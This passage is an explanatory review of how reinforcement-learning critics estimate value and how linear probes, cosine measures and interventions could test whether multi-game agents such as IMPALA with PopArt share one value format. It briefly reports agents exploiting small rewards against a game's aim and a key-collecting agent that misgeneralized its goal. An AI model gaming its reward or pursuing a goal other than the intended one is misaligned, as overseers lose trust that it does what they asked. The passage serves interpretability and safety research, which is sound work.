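# Do game-playing agents represent expected success in one shared format across games?

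## What a critic computes and why expected success can be read from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, usually the pixels on the screen) and picks an action. The game then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Many agents have two parts: an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This design is still standard, and one of the seven parts of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers it and its close relatives.

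These agents are unusually convenient to study because the critic is trained to output an estimate of expected future reward, whereas researchers have to search for most of what a neural network represents. How the network represents that estimate internally is still an open question. A network that plays many games might represent "this is going well" in the same way in all of them, in a different way in each, or in some mixture of the two. The part that picks actions may or may not represent the estimate too.

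### Reward, return and value

A reward belongs to a single step. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment onwards, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 now, 0 at the next step and 5 at the step after that, and then the game ends. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. Counted from the next step, it is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The return now equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step: 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. Most methods for training a critic use this identity. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, gives an intuitive reason for discounting (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one (an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not have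 a finite total).

Nobody knows the return in advance, because both the game and the agent can behave randomly. The agent picks actions using its policy, in practice a network that gives each available action a probability. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent would get from that state if it kept following its current policy. If it would get 5.05 in half of its attempts and 1 in the other half, the value is 3.025. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state, and a stronger policy gives the same state a higher value.

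The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference between the action value and the state's value. If firing has an action value of 4 and waiting has 2, and the policy picks each half the time, then the state has a value of 3, firing has an advantage of +1 and waiting has −1. Both advantages would be the same if both action values were a hundred higher, so an advantage ranks actions within a state but does not show whether the state is good.

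*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the platform game Ninja, where an agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The agent finishes one level in 24 steps and another in 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value at the start is about 7.9 for the short level and about 6.1 for the long one, although the agent wins both. Value differs from success because it also depends on how fast reward comes in and how much time is left.

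### How the two parts learn

In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that plays a short stretch of the game with its current policy. For each state visited, the algorithm computes a target by adding the rewards received during the stretch to the critic's discounted estimate for the state where the stretch ended. Using an estimate in the target is known as bootstrapping; the alternative is to wait for the end of the game and use the full observed return. The critic learns by regression, with each update reducing the squared gap between its estimate and the target. The actor's update raises the probability of the action taken if the target exceeds the critic's estimate, meaning that play went better than predicted, and lowers it if the target falls below the estimate.

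For example, if the critic values a state at 3, and the agent collects rewards of 1 and then 0 before landing in a state the critic values at 4, the target with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24. The critic's estimate for the starting state moves up from 3 towards 4.24, and the action becomes more likely in proportion to the difference of 1.24, which is an estimate of the action's advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used variant, keeps this scheme but limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy.

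So the critic serves as a baseline for training the actor. It makes the actor's updates less noisy, and after training the agent can play without it. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) explain that their agent uses its value estimates only to steady the policy updates and does not need them to choose an action.

Inside the network, a stack of layers called the torso turns the observation into a list of numbers, the features. Output layers called heads read those features. The 2016 agent of Mnih and colleagues has one head that gives action probabilities and one that gives value, on top of a single torso. The value head is linear, so its estimate is just a weighted sum of features plus a constant:

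V(s) = w · f(s) + b

Here f(s) stands for the features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Anyone who has the features and the weights can compute the agent's estimate at any frame.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) calls a network shared when the actor and critic use one torso, and decoupled when each has its own. According to *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), which proposes a compromise between the two, sharing lets useful features serve both parts, while separation stops the two training objectives from interfering with each other. Raileanu and Fergus add that the actor's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so a torso trained without the critic's denser signal can fail to learn much. In a shared network, the critic's training shapes the features that the actor reads,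 so value will be found in them whether or not the choice of action depends on it.

### Atari, Procgen and two kinds of variety

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s, into test environments, and researchers commonly use a set of about 60. The games share little beyond the hardware, and their scoring scales differ widely. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports a skilled human's typical scores as 28,010 in Seaquest, 31 in Breakout and −3 in Pong.

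With raw scores, a value of 30 would be very high in one game and negligible in another. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that almost all Atari agents rescale their rewards in some way. A common method is clipping, which replaces every reward with −1, 0 or 1. Hessel and colleagues point out that in a game without negative rewards, a clipped agent learns to score often instead of scoring a lot. Clipping also doesn't put games on one scale, because some games give rewards every second and others rarely do. Machado and colleagues also warn that an agent can collect points by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the aim of the game. Its critic could correctly output a high value throughout.

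The other collection is Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It has 16 games, all with the same picture size and the same 15 actions. An algorithm generates each level afresh, with its own layout, graphics and placement of objects, so researchers can detect memorization by testing agents on levels they haven't seen. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets overfit heavily, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents met the levels in a fixed order, roughly as an Atari player does. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about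 the game.

Testing an agent on new levels of a game doesn't show whether its way of representing value would carry over to other games. An agent trained on 10,000 levels of one Procgen game has seen 10,000 layouts but only one rule for earning reward. If its critic also works on level 10,001, the form of its estimate carries over between layouts, but it might not carry over to a game with different rules and another source of reward. Most of these agents had no chance to show whether it would, since the usual practice on both benchmarks is to train a new agent for each game. A typical critic has therefore only ever estimated value in one game.

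### Reading the estimate

Mnih and colleagues published an early plot of a learned value estimate in 2013. Their agent has no separate actor. It computes a value for each available action and, apart from occasional random moves, takes the action with the highest value. The plot shows the predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The value jumps when an enemy appears at the left of the screen, peaks just before the agent's torpedo hits, and drops back to roughly where it began once the enemy is gone.

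The value falls just after the agent succeeds because the estimate covers only future rewards, and that reward has already arrived. This makes it different from a running score. Because training used clipped rewards, the height of the curve reflects how many hits the agent expects and how soon, regardless of how many points each hit adds on screen. The plot is modest evidence, since it covers well under half a minute of one game, but it does show that a network trained on pixels and score changes can produce an estimate that follows events sensibly before the reward arrives.

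Researchers can read a network's own value output directly. To look for value elsewhere, such as in an actor with its own torso, they use a linear probe, a technique introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They freeze the trained network, run it on many inputs and record one layer's activations. They then fit a weighted sum of those activations to a known quantity and test its predictions on held-out inputs. For example, *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that detect software flaws, uses a probe to predict the number of lines in a piece of code from a model's hidden states. To probe for value, researchers predict the return that followed each recorded frame.

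A value probe has the same mathematical form as a linear critic head, but it is fitted after training and doesn't change the network. If it predicts return well, the layer it reads contains information about return that a weighted sum can extract. The network may not use that information, though. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with return, such as the number of lives left.

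### What training guarantees

Training pushes the critic's output towards the expected discounted return under the current policy, in the units of the clipped rewards. This is guaranteed only in the states the agent visits, but it is enough to call the output a value estimate.

This does not guarantee that the critic's estimates are accurate. Its training targets include its own earlier estimates, and the policy keeps changing as the critic learns. In a new level that is only partly visible, an agent may be unable to tell how long the level is, and therefore unable to predict its return. Raileanu and Fergus argue that critics compensate for this during training by relying on incidental details. In their Ninja example, a critic can learn to associate a black background with high value because the short level happens to have one. Its estimates would then be wrong for long levels with a black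 background, even though they were right in training.

Training does not require the actor to represent expected success either. Choosing the better of two actions requires only their ranking, so researchers have to probe actor networks to find out whether they also represent value. The critic's training also never compares one game with another. Each update compares one estimate with one target, so a network can estimate value in Pong with features that play no role in Seaquest. Some designs even give each game its own value output. A network could still develop one format for all games, but training does not directly require it, so finding out whether it has takes a test across games.

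### Why anyone asks

Much of the interest comes from AI safety research, where people want to know what goal a trained agent pursues outside its training environment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, but keys outnumbered boxes in the test. The agent still collected keys competently, even though it had no use for most of them. During training, the goals of collecting keys and opening boxes had produced much the same behaviour.

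Watching behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that this requires strong assumptions, including that the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments. The study therefore adds probes to its behavioural tests. Some theories of what training produces deliberately describe only behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, treats a motivation as a summary of what an AI does with its inputs, without claiming that the AI contains a matching mechanism.

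The post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours agents that reason about reward itself over agents that have only learned behaviours that happen to earn it. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking agents more likely. A comment on the post adds that what the agent learns in one environment has to transfer to the others. Little would transfer if the agent had a separate routine for each game and represented success differently in each. An internal signal for success shared across all environments would be some evidence that the agent pursues something general. The evidence would be stronger if the signal were found in the actor, because training gives every critic a value estimate, even when its actor has learned only a collection of habits.

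## What one shared format would mean and how to test for it

"One shared format" needs a precise meaning before anyone can test for it. Suppose a single network plays several games, and one of its layers produces the features f(s) for each frame. In each game i, a linear readout can estimate value from those features:

V_i(s) = w_i · f(s) + b_i

The estimate rises fastest when the features change in the direction of the weight vector w_i, which is called the game's value direction. The vector's length sets the scale of the estimate, and b_i sets its offset. Whether the games share a format depends on how their weight vectors relate to each other and on which features vary in each game.

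### Four possible arrangements

- Identical readouts: every game has the same w and the same b. Features that correspond to a return of 5 in Pong also correspond to a return of 5 in Seaquest.
- Rescaled readouts: every game has the same direction, but its own scale and offset. A step along the direction always means that play is going better, though it may be worth 1 point in one game and 100 in another.
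- Different directions within common features: the games draw on the same features, such as "an enemy is close" or "the path is clear", but weight them differently.
- Separate subspaces: activity in each game varies along its own set of directions, and the game's value direction lies within that set.

A shared format here means that one direction represents value in every game, whether the games' readouts are identical or differ only in scale. A network's format can also be partly shared, for instance with a weak direction common to all games and stronger directions specific to each.

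### An example with three features

An example layer has three features, x, y and z. In game A, x and y vary from frame to frame, z stays at zero, and value equals x. A probe fitted on game A has the weights (1, 0, 0), so its prediction for any frame is that frame's x. The table shows the results of applying this probe, unchanged, to four frames of game B, which has four versions, one for each arrangement.

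Two scores, R² and rank correlation, measure how well the predictions match the true returns. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared prediction error to the total squared deviation of the true returns from their mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for predictions worse than that. Rank correlation compares only how the predicted and true returns order the frames. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

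| Arrangement | Probe's prediction (x) | True value in game B | Cosine | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical readouts (value = x) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled readouts (value = 10x + 5) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 15, 25, 35, 45 | 1 | −5.86 | 1 |
| Different directions (value = y) | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Separate subspaces (value = z) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −5 | undefined |

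With rescaled readouts, the errors are 14, 23, 32 and 41. Their squares add up to 3,430, while the squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to 500, so R² is 1 − 6.86 = −5.86. The probe still puts all four frames in the right order, so the direction carries over perfectly between the games, although someone who looked only at R² would conclude that nothing does. When value depends on y instead, both scores fail, because x contains no information about the order of the frames.

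The cosine is 0 both when the games use different directions in a shared subspace and when they use separate subspaces, so a researcher needs another measurement to distinguish the two cases. The researcher can find the main directions along which activity varies in game A and calculate how much of game B's variance they capture. In the example, those directions capture all of it when value depends on y and none of it when value depends on z.

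Fitting one probe to both games at once gives a misleading answer here. With separate subspaces, value is x in game A and z in game B. The weights (1, 0, 1) then predict value perfectly in both games, because z is always zero in game A and x is always zero in game B. If value is instead x in one game and y in the other, and both features vary freely, no single set of weights predicts value perfectly in both. The probe therefore succeeds on the arrangement with the least sharing and fails on one with more, so success on the games it was fitted on is weak evidence of a common format.

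### Comparing directions

The cosine between two value directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Because this removes the effect of length, two readouts that are identical or differ only in scale have a cosine of 1. Unrelated directions in a large network have a cosine close to 0, typically about 0.04 in size with 512 features.

The ordinary cosine counts every feature equally, even one that hardly ever changes. Suppose the probe for game A has the weights (1, 0, 5) and the probe for game B has (1, 0, −5). Their cosine is −0.92, as if the games represented value in nearly opposite ways. But if x has a standard deviation of 1 in game B and z one of only 0.01, z barely affects either prediction, and fitting leaves its weight close to arbitrary. A better measure weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the features in the game where the test takes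 place:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

This is called the Mahalanobis cosine, and it equals the correlation between the two probes' predictions on that game's frames. In the example, with x and z uncorrelated, it is 0.995.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. It reports tests on language models, in which probes were fitted on one dataset, for example to separate true statements from false ones, and tested on others. In every condition, the weighted cosine accounted for more than 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The paper's mathematical explanation covers two-class problems with classes of about equal size, so it doesn't apply directly to a continuous quantity like return. Splitting each game's frames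 at the median return would produce such classes. The fit was also looser for probes defined by the difference between the two classes' average activations. Computing the weighted cosine requires returns from the second game too, since that game needs its own probe.

### Testing a probe on another game

The cross-game probe test fits a value probe on some games and applies it unchanged to others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of test to define a shared, or "abstract", format in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned which response to give to each of four images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. They counted a variable as abstract only if a decoder for it still worked in conditions left out of its training.

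Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder identified which set of rules was in force from activity in one prefrontal area, with an accuracy of about 0.9. Decoders trained on some conditions and tested on others performed at chance, so the information was present in every condition but not in a common form. Decoders for expected reward did generalize across conditions in all three brain areas. For game-playing agents, good value probes in each of 16 games would therefore not show whether the agents represent value in a shared format.

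*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is a close precedent for a study across games. It looked for a common representation of truth in language models, using five kinds of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes fitted on one kind of statement worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each.

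Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between pairs of datasets, because a probe fitted on one domain mixes general and specific directions. One failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against a shared format. But a probe fitted on several domains together can succeed by adding up their specific directions, as (1, 0, 1) did in the three-feature example. Leaving out one game at a time deals with both problems. A probe fitted on 15 Procgen games can work on the sixteenth only if it relies on what the games have in common, because a sum of 15 game-specific directions would not help there.

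Scores far below chance need separate treatment. In the same study, a probe fitted on cases where the user expected false statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary cases. Similarly, in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained on a player's own left-right position scored 0.32 on the position of prey the player was not chasing, which means the axis was inverted. A rank correlation near −1 between two games would mean that both use the same line through activation space, with high value at opposite ends.

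Neuroscientists have used tests like this to check whether the brain values different goods in a "common currency". *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories* describes classifiers that were trained on brain activity for one category, such as leisure activities, and predicted preferences in another, such as snack foods. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) trained a decoder on lotteries shown on a screen and used it to decode the value of spoken lotteries, then did the reverse. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* raises the objection that, in tests that use only rewards, the decoder may be picking up importance instead of value, because larger rewards are also more important. A study of game agents would need games with penalties to rule that out.

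### Pushing activations along a direction

The network may not use the information that a probe can read from a layer. To check, the researcher adds a small multiple of game A's value direction to the activations while the agent plays game B, and measures the change in the critic's output and the action probabilities. In the three-feature example, raising x by 1 in game B raises the value estimate by 1 with identical readouts, by 10 with rescaled ones, and not at all in the other two cases. Adding a random vector of the same size gives a baseline, and adding a vector along game B's own value direction shows how large an effect is possible.

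Intervening on a layer that a linear value head reads directly adds nothing to comparing the directions with the head's weights, because those weights determine the result. Interventions are more useful in earlier layers, where the change still has to pass through several nonlinear layers. In the truth study, pushing along directions specific to one domain made the language model more confident in correct answers, whereas pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. Interventions are therefore worth running, because a direction can be readable in every domain and still play little part in what the network does.

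A null result for the actor would be hard to interpret. Choosing an action requires only ranking the available actions, so an actor could represent value and still act the same after the push.

### When game identity passes for value

The most serious confound arises when a researcher pools frames from several games and computes a single score for the probe. Suppose two games contribute equal numbers of frames. Returns in the first have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and returns in the second have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50. A probe that can only tell the games apart can predict 10 for every frame of the first and 1,000 for every frame of the second.

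The overall mean is 505, and each game's mean lies 495 away from it, so the variance between the games is 495² = 245,025. The variance within the games averages (1² + 50²)/2 = 1,250.5. The probe's R² is therefore 245,025 / 246,275.5, or about 0.995, even though it cannot distinguish winning positions from losing ones in either game. The background color may be enough to identify the game. Rank correlation doesn't help much, because this probe would still score about 0.87 over the pooled frames.

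Scoring each game separately removes the problem, because a constant prediction has an R² of at most 0 within a game and doesn't rank its frames. Testing on held-out games also works if the score is computed within each game, since knowing which game is on the screen doesn't help rank its frames. Standardizing returns before fitting, by subtracting each game's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, is also sensible. Otherwise, a game with small returns will have little effect on the fit, because even large relative errors in that game add little to the total error.

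The same confound exists within a single game. A probe could identify a level from an incidental detail, such as the black background in Raileanu and Fergus's Ninja example, and predict that level's typical return. Test frames should therefore come from levels absent from the probe's training data. They should also never come from the same episodes as training frames, because neighboring frames are almost identical.

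### Other controls

Value usually changes smoothly over an episode, and so do many other things. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied a standard analysis for finding neurons that represent the value of an action to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, with no connection to any task. The analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when about 10% would be expected by chance. Comparing each neuron with values from other sessions brought the error rate back to chance, but adding trials or shuffling the neural data within blocks of trials did not help. In real recordings from rats, this stricter comparison cut the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. A later reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, accepts that slow fluctuations in both neural activity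 and action values make such claims hard to establish.

Those results concern significance tests on single neurons. Random drift is less likely to mislead a probe scored on new episodes, because drift in one episode won't predict return in the next. Drift that follows the same course in every episode can still mislead it. The usual shuffled-label control refits the probe after scrambling the returns. If it scrambles them frame by frame, it can miss this shared drift, because it also destroys the returns' smooth rise and fall. A stricter version pairs the activations from one episode with the whole sequence of returns from another. If the probe does equally well on these mismatched pairs, it is detecting something like elapsed time.

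Another control repeats the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights still preserve much of the information in the image, such as how many enemies are left, and a linear probe may be able to predict return from it. Only the improvement over the untrained network can be attributed to learning.

Simple predictors need the same comparison, because time remaining, current score and number of lives can each predict return without any network. In a game that pays 1 point per step for a fixed number of steps, the undiscounted return is exactly the time remaining. Testing on held-out games doesn't remove this problem, because time remaining could predict return in all of them. It helps to include games where value rises as time remaining falls, such as those with a single reward at the goal, where value rises as the agent gets closer.

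A value probe of the actor may also pick up action preferences instead of value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated a learner that adjusts its choice probabilities directly and never computes a value. The standard analysis classified 38% of the neurons that represented its choice probabilities as action-value neurons. An actor's preferences are likely to be correlated with value in the same way, so a researcher has to check that a value probe does better than one based on the action probabilities alone.

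### Where in the network to look

Some multi-game agents have a single value head for all games, while others have one per game. A single linear head applies the same weights w and bias b to the last layer's features in every game. If its value estimates are accurate, one direction in that layer must track value across all the games. Finding that direction therefore doesn't show that the agent developed a shared format on its own, because the designer's choice of a single head required one.

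Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, state that in transformers, the networks behind language models, whatever a linear output reads must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. To see what happens without that constraint, they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output block and trained it on division in modular arithmetic. The network reached about 95% accuracy. A linear probe on the same activations succeeded in runs where the network had arranged its numbers in a regular circular pattern, but was only about 20% accurate in runs where it had not.

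At the last layer, a probe fitted on game A alone might still fail on game B, even though both games share a head, because the head's weights can be a sum of parts that serve different games. That failure would suggest that the agent represents expected success in separate subspaces for the two games.

Training on an output can also create a common format in the layer that feeds it. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a decoder could recover all 35 from the last hidden layer. But it generalized to digits left out of its training only for the two splits that the network had learned to report. By analogy, we should expect a critic to have a fairly general value direction close to its output.

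Earlier layers are a better test than the last one, because the nonlinear steps between them and the value head could convert game-specific features into a common estimate. An actor with its own torso is a better test still. No value head uses its features, so a value direction that worked across games would have to come from learning to act. If each game has its own value head, the critic's last layer is also worth testing, because the heads could use different directions.

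### What theory predicts

The most explicit prediction comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016). The paper assumes that the expected reward for each step is a weighted sum of features of that step, r = φ · w. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of those features under a given policy. Because the weights are the same at every step, the action value is the same weighted sum of the successor features, Q = ψ · w.

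For example, let φ count coins, gems and collisions, and suppose the agent's expected discounted totals from its current state are ψ = (3, 2, 1). The value is 3 if a task gives a reward of 1 per coin, and 2 if it gives 1 per gem. If it gives 1 per coin and subtracts 2 per collision, the value is 3 − 2 = 1. Only the weights change, not the expected totals, so the tasks share features but have different value directions. In one of the experiments, the agent moved through four rooms with three classes of objects, whose rewards were redrawn between −1 and 1 for each of 250 tasks. The value directions of two such tasks can be at any angle to each other, and can even be opposite.

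The same equations also allow a shared direction. Barreto and colleagues point out that one of the features can be the reward itself. If a network first converted each game's events into reward in that game, and then predicted the discounted sum of that reward, value could be read along the same direction in every game. Successor features are therefore compatible with either outcome, depending on whether the network makes this conversion and in which layer. Successor features also assume that tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. In addition, ψ describes a single policy, whereas an agent plays different games in different ways.

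Earlier work on multi-task value functions built common features into the design. *Learning Shared Representations for Value Functions in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2016) gave each task in one environment its own weight vector over a small set of learned features, with a penalty that encouraged tasks to use the same ones. *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues, 2020) used separate input and output blocks for each task, with shared layers in between. It also proved an upper bound on the average error. The part of the bound due to learning the shared layers shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. The part due to the task-specific blocks does not shrink in this way, and the shared layers have to be large enough to serve every task.

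This is a reason to expect a network to share features across tasks, but not to expect its value directions to align, because each task keeps its own output block. The bound also concerns prediction error, and a network could reach the same error with quite different internal arrangements. Atari games share neither rules nor dynamics, so theory gives even less reason to expect a single value direction across them, except where a common value head imposes one.

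## How agents trained on many games at once output value

The design of a multi-game agent's value output partly determines, before any training, whether the agent represents value in one format across games. A single linear output forces all games to share one value direction in the last layer. Separate outputs on top of shared features allow a shared direction but don't require it, and separate critic networks have no shared last-layer features to compare. Researchers have mostly chosen among these designs to get higher scores, so their comparisons are better evidence of what makes training work than of how the trained networks represent value.

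### One output for 57 games

The early multi-game agent in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) used the simplest design, a single set of weights trained on 57 Atari games. Many copies of the agent play at the same time and send short recordings of play to a central learner, which updates the network. The learner is usually a few updates ahead of the copies, so the recordings come from a slightly outdated policy. V-trace corrects the critic's targets for this by giving less weight to what followed actions that the current policy is less likely to take than the old one was.

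IMPALA's network processes the image and passes the result to a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next. The action probabilities and the value are both linear functions of that layer's output. The critic uses the same weights w and constant b in all 57 games, and the agent has to work out from the screen which game it is playing.

This arrangement causes problems when games give rewards on different scales. Hessel and colleagues found that, during training on raw rewards, the average return exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. If a critic's estimates are off by a tenth of those amounts, the errors are 250 and 1.5, so a Crazy Climber frame changes the critic about 167 times as much as a Bowling frame. The actor has the same problem, because the same kind of error scales its updates. A network trained on both games at once will therefore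 mostly learn Crazy Climber.

A single value output shared across games can also lead the critic to confound game identity with expected success. Recognizing the game removes most of the squared error, so the value direction would mix how high scores usually are in that game with how well the agent is currently doing.

### PopArt: one row and one scale per game

Hessel and colleagues kept IMPALA's network and changed how it outputs value. Their method, PopArt, gives each game i its own linear output, and that output predicts a normalized value n instead of the value itself:

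n_i(s) = w_i · f(s) + b_i

V_i(s) = σ_i n_i(s) + μ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the returns in game i. The weight vectors w_i form the rows of a matrix with one row per game. After each stretch of play in game i, the algorithm takes the average target G over the stretch and updates two running averages:

μ_i ← (1 − β)μ_i + βG

ν_i ← (1 − β)ν_i + βG²

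The standard deviation is then σ_i = √(ν_i − μ_i²). With the published setting of β = 0.0003, the estimates mostly reflect the last few thousand stretches of play in that game.

Both parts of the agent learn from the normalized error, (G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(s). If play goes one standard deviation better than predicted, the error is 1, whether a standard deviation is five points or a thousand. Training on game i changes the shared layers, the policy, and that game's row in the value output, but not the other games' rows. The policy doesn't receive the game's index, and the agent doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions, so it can play without the index that selects a row.

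Normalizing creates a new difficulty, because μ_i and σ_i move as the agent improves. Suppose a game has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the network outputs 0.5 for some state. The value is 20 × 0.5 + 100 = 110. If the statistics then rise to 150 and 40, the same output would mean 40 × 0.5 + 150 = 170, although nothing has happened to change the estimate for that state. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the row and its constant whenever the statistics change from μ, σ to μ′, σ′:

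w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

In the example, with b = 0, the weighted sum falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the constant becomes (100 − 150)/40 = −1.25. The normalized output is now −1, and the value is 40 × (−1) + 150 = 110, as before.

This update multiplies the whole row by σ/σ′, which is positive, so it changes the row's length but not its direction. Converting back to raw units multiplies the row by σ_i, which doesn't change its direction either. Only learning can change the direction, so the direction of w_i in a trained agent is the value direction of game i at the last layer. Anyone with the trained weights could compute the cosine between every pair of rows, 1,596 pairs for 57 games. Hessel and colleagues do not report these cosines, so it remains unknown whether the rows are nearly parallel or nearly at right angles.

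The ordinary cosine could understate how similar two rows are in use, because a row keeps its random starting weight for any feature that stays at zero throughout its game. The covariance-weighted cosine avoids this, but it requires both the weights and recordings of the features during play.

### What normalization did for the scores

The scores below are medians over the 57 games, scaled so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Test games begin either after a random delay (random starts) or from points that people reached in play (human starts).

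| Agent | Clipped rewards, random starts | Clipped rewards, human starts | Raw rewards, random starts | Raw rewards, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% |

When trained on raw rewards, IMPALA learned nothing in at least half of the games, but with PopArt it did almost as well as on clipped rewards. PopArt also nearly doubled the score on clipped rewards, so clipping had hidden part of the problem without solving it.

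PopArt changes both the scale of the updates and the number of value outputs, so Hessel and colleagues trained a third agent with a separate value output for each game and no normalization. Its critic could use a different direction for each of the 57 games, but the agent did slightly worse than IMPALA with both kinds of reward. This suggests that the single shared direction did not limit IMPALA's performance.

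Giving each game its own output doesn't solve the scaling problem by itself, because the games still share the layers underneath. Each game's error is multiplied by the weights of its output before it reaches those layers, and a game with large returns has both larger errors and larger weights. The result on clipped rewards is more informative than the result on raw rewards, because neither agent learned much on raw rewards.

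The experiments leave out one combination, a single row shared by all games with a separate mean and standard deviation for each. Comparing that agent with PopArt would show whether games benefit from having their own directions once their returns are on one scale. There is a practical reason for leaving it out, since PopArt keeps its estimates steady by rescaling a game's row, and rescaling a shared row to suit Crazy Climber would disturb the estimates in the other 56 games.

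PopArt also helped on DmLab-30, a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks, raising the average score on the training tasks from 60.6% to 73.5%. These tasks have much more in common than Atari games do, and the gain was smaller than on Atari, though the two benchmarks combine their scores differently.

### One output and a label for the task

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, returned to a single output for all tasks. Their method, BRC, handles differences between tasks in other ways. They tested it on more than 280 tasks, mostly with simulated robots but also including some Atari games. The robot agents have an actor and a critic in separate networks. The Atari agent learns action values and has no actor, so its results provide no evidence about what an actor represents.

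BRC puts returns on a common scale by tracking the largest absolute return the agent has seen so far in each task. It divides the task's rewards by that number and multiplies them by 10. If the largest return so far is 500, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1. In the robot tasks, the divisor also accounts for the bonus that agents receive for varying their actions. All returns then lie between −10 and 10.

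The critic assigns a probability to each of 101 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10, and its value estimate is their probability-weighted average. Training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which depends much less on the size of the returns than squared error does. Nauman and colleagues compared squared error, squared error with normalized returns, and cross-entropy with normalized returns on nine tasks with a humanoid robot. With plain squared error, the size of the updates varied widely from task to task. Normalizing the returns helped somewhat, while normalizing them and switching to cross-entropy balanced the tasks well.

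This kind of output changes the geometry. If u_k is the weight vector for the k-th value z_k, and p_k is its probability, then the value rises fastest in the direction

Σ p_k (z_k − V) u_k

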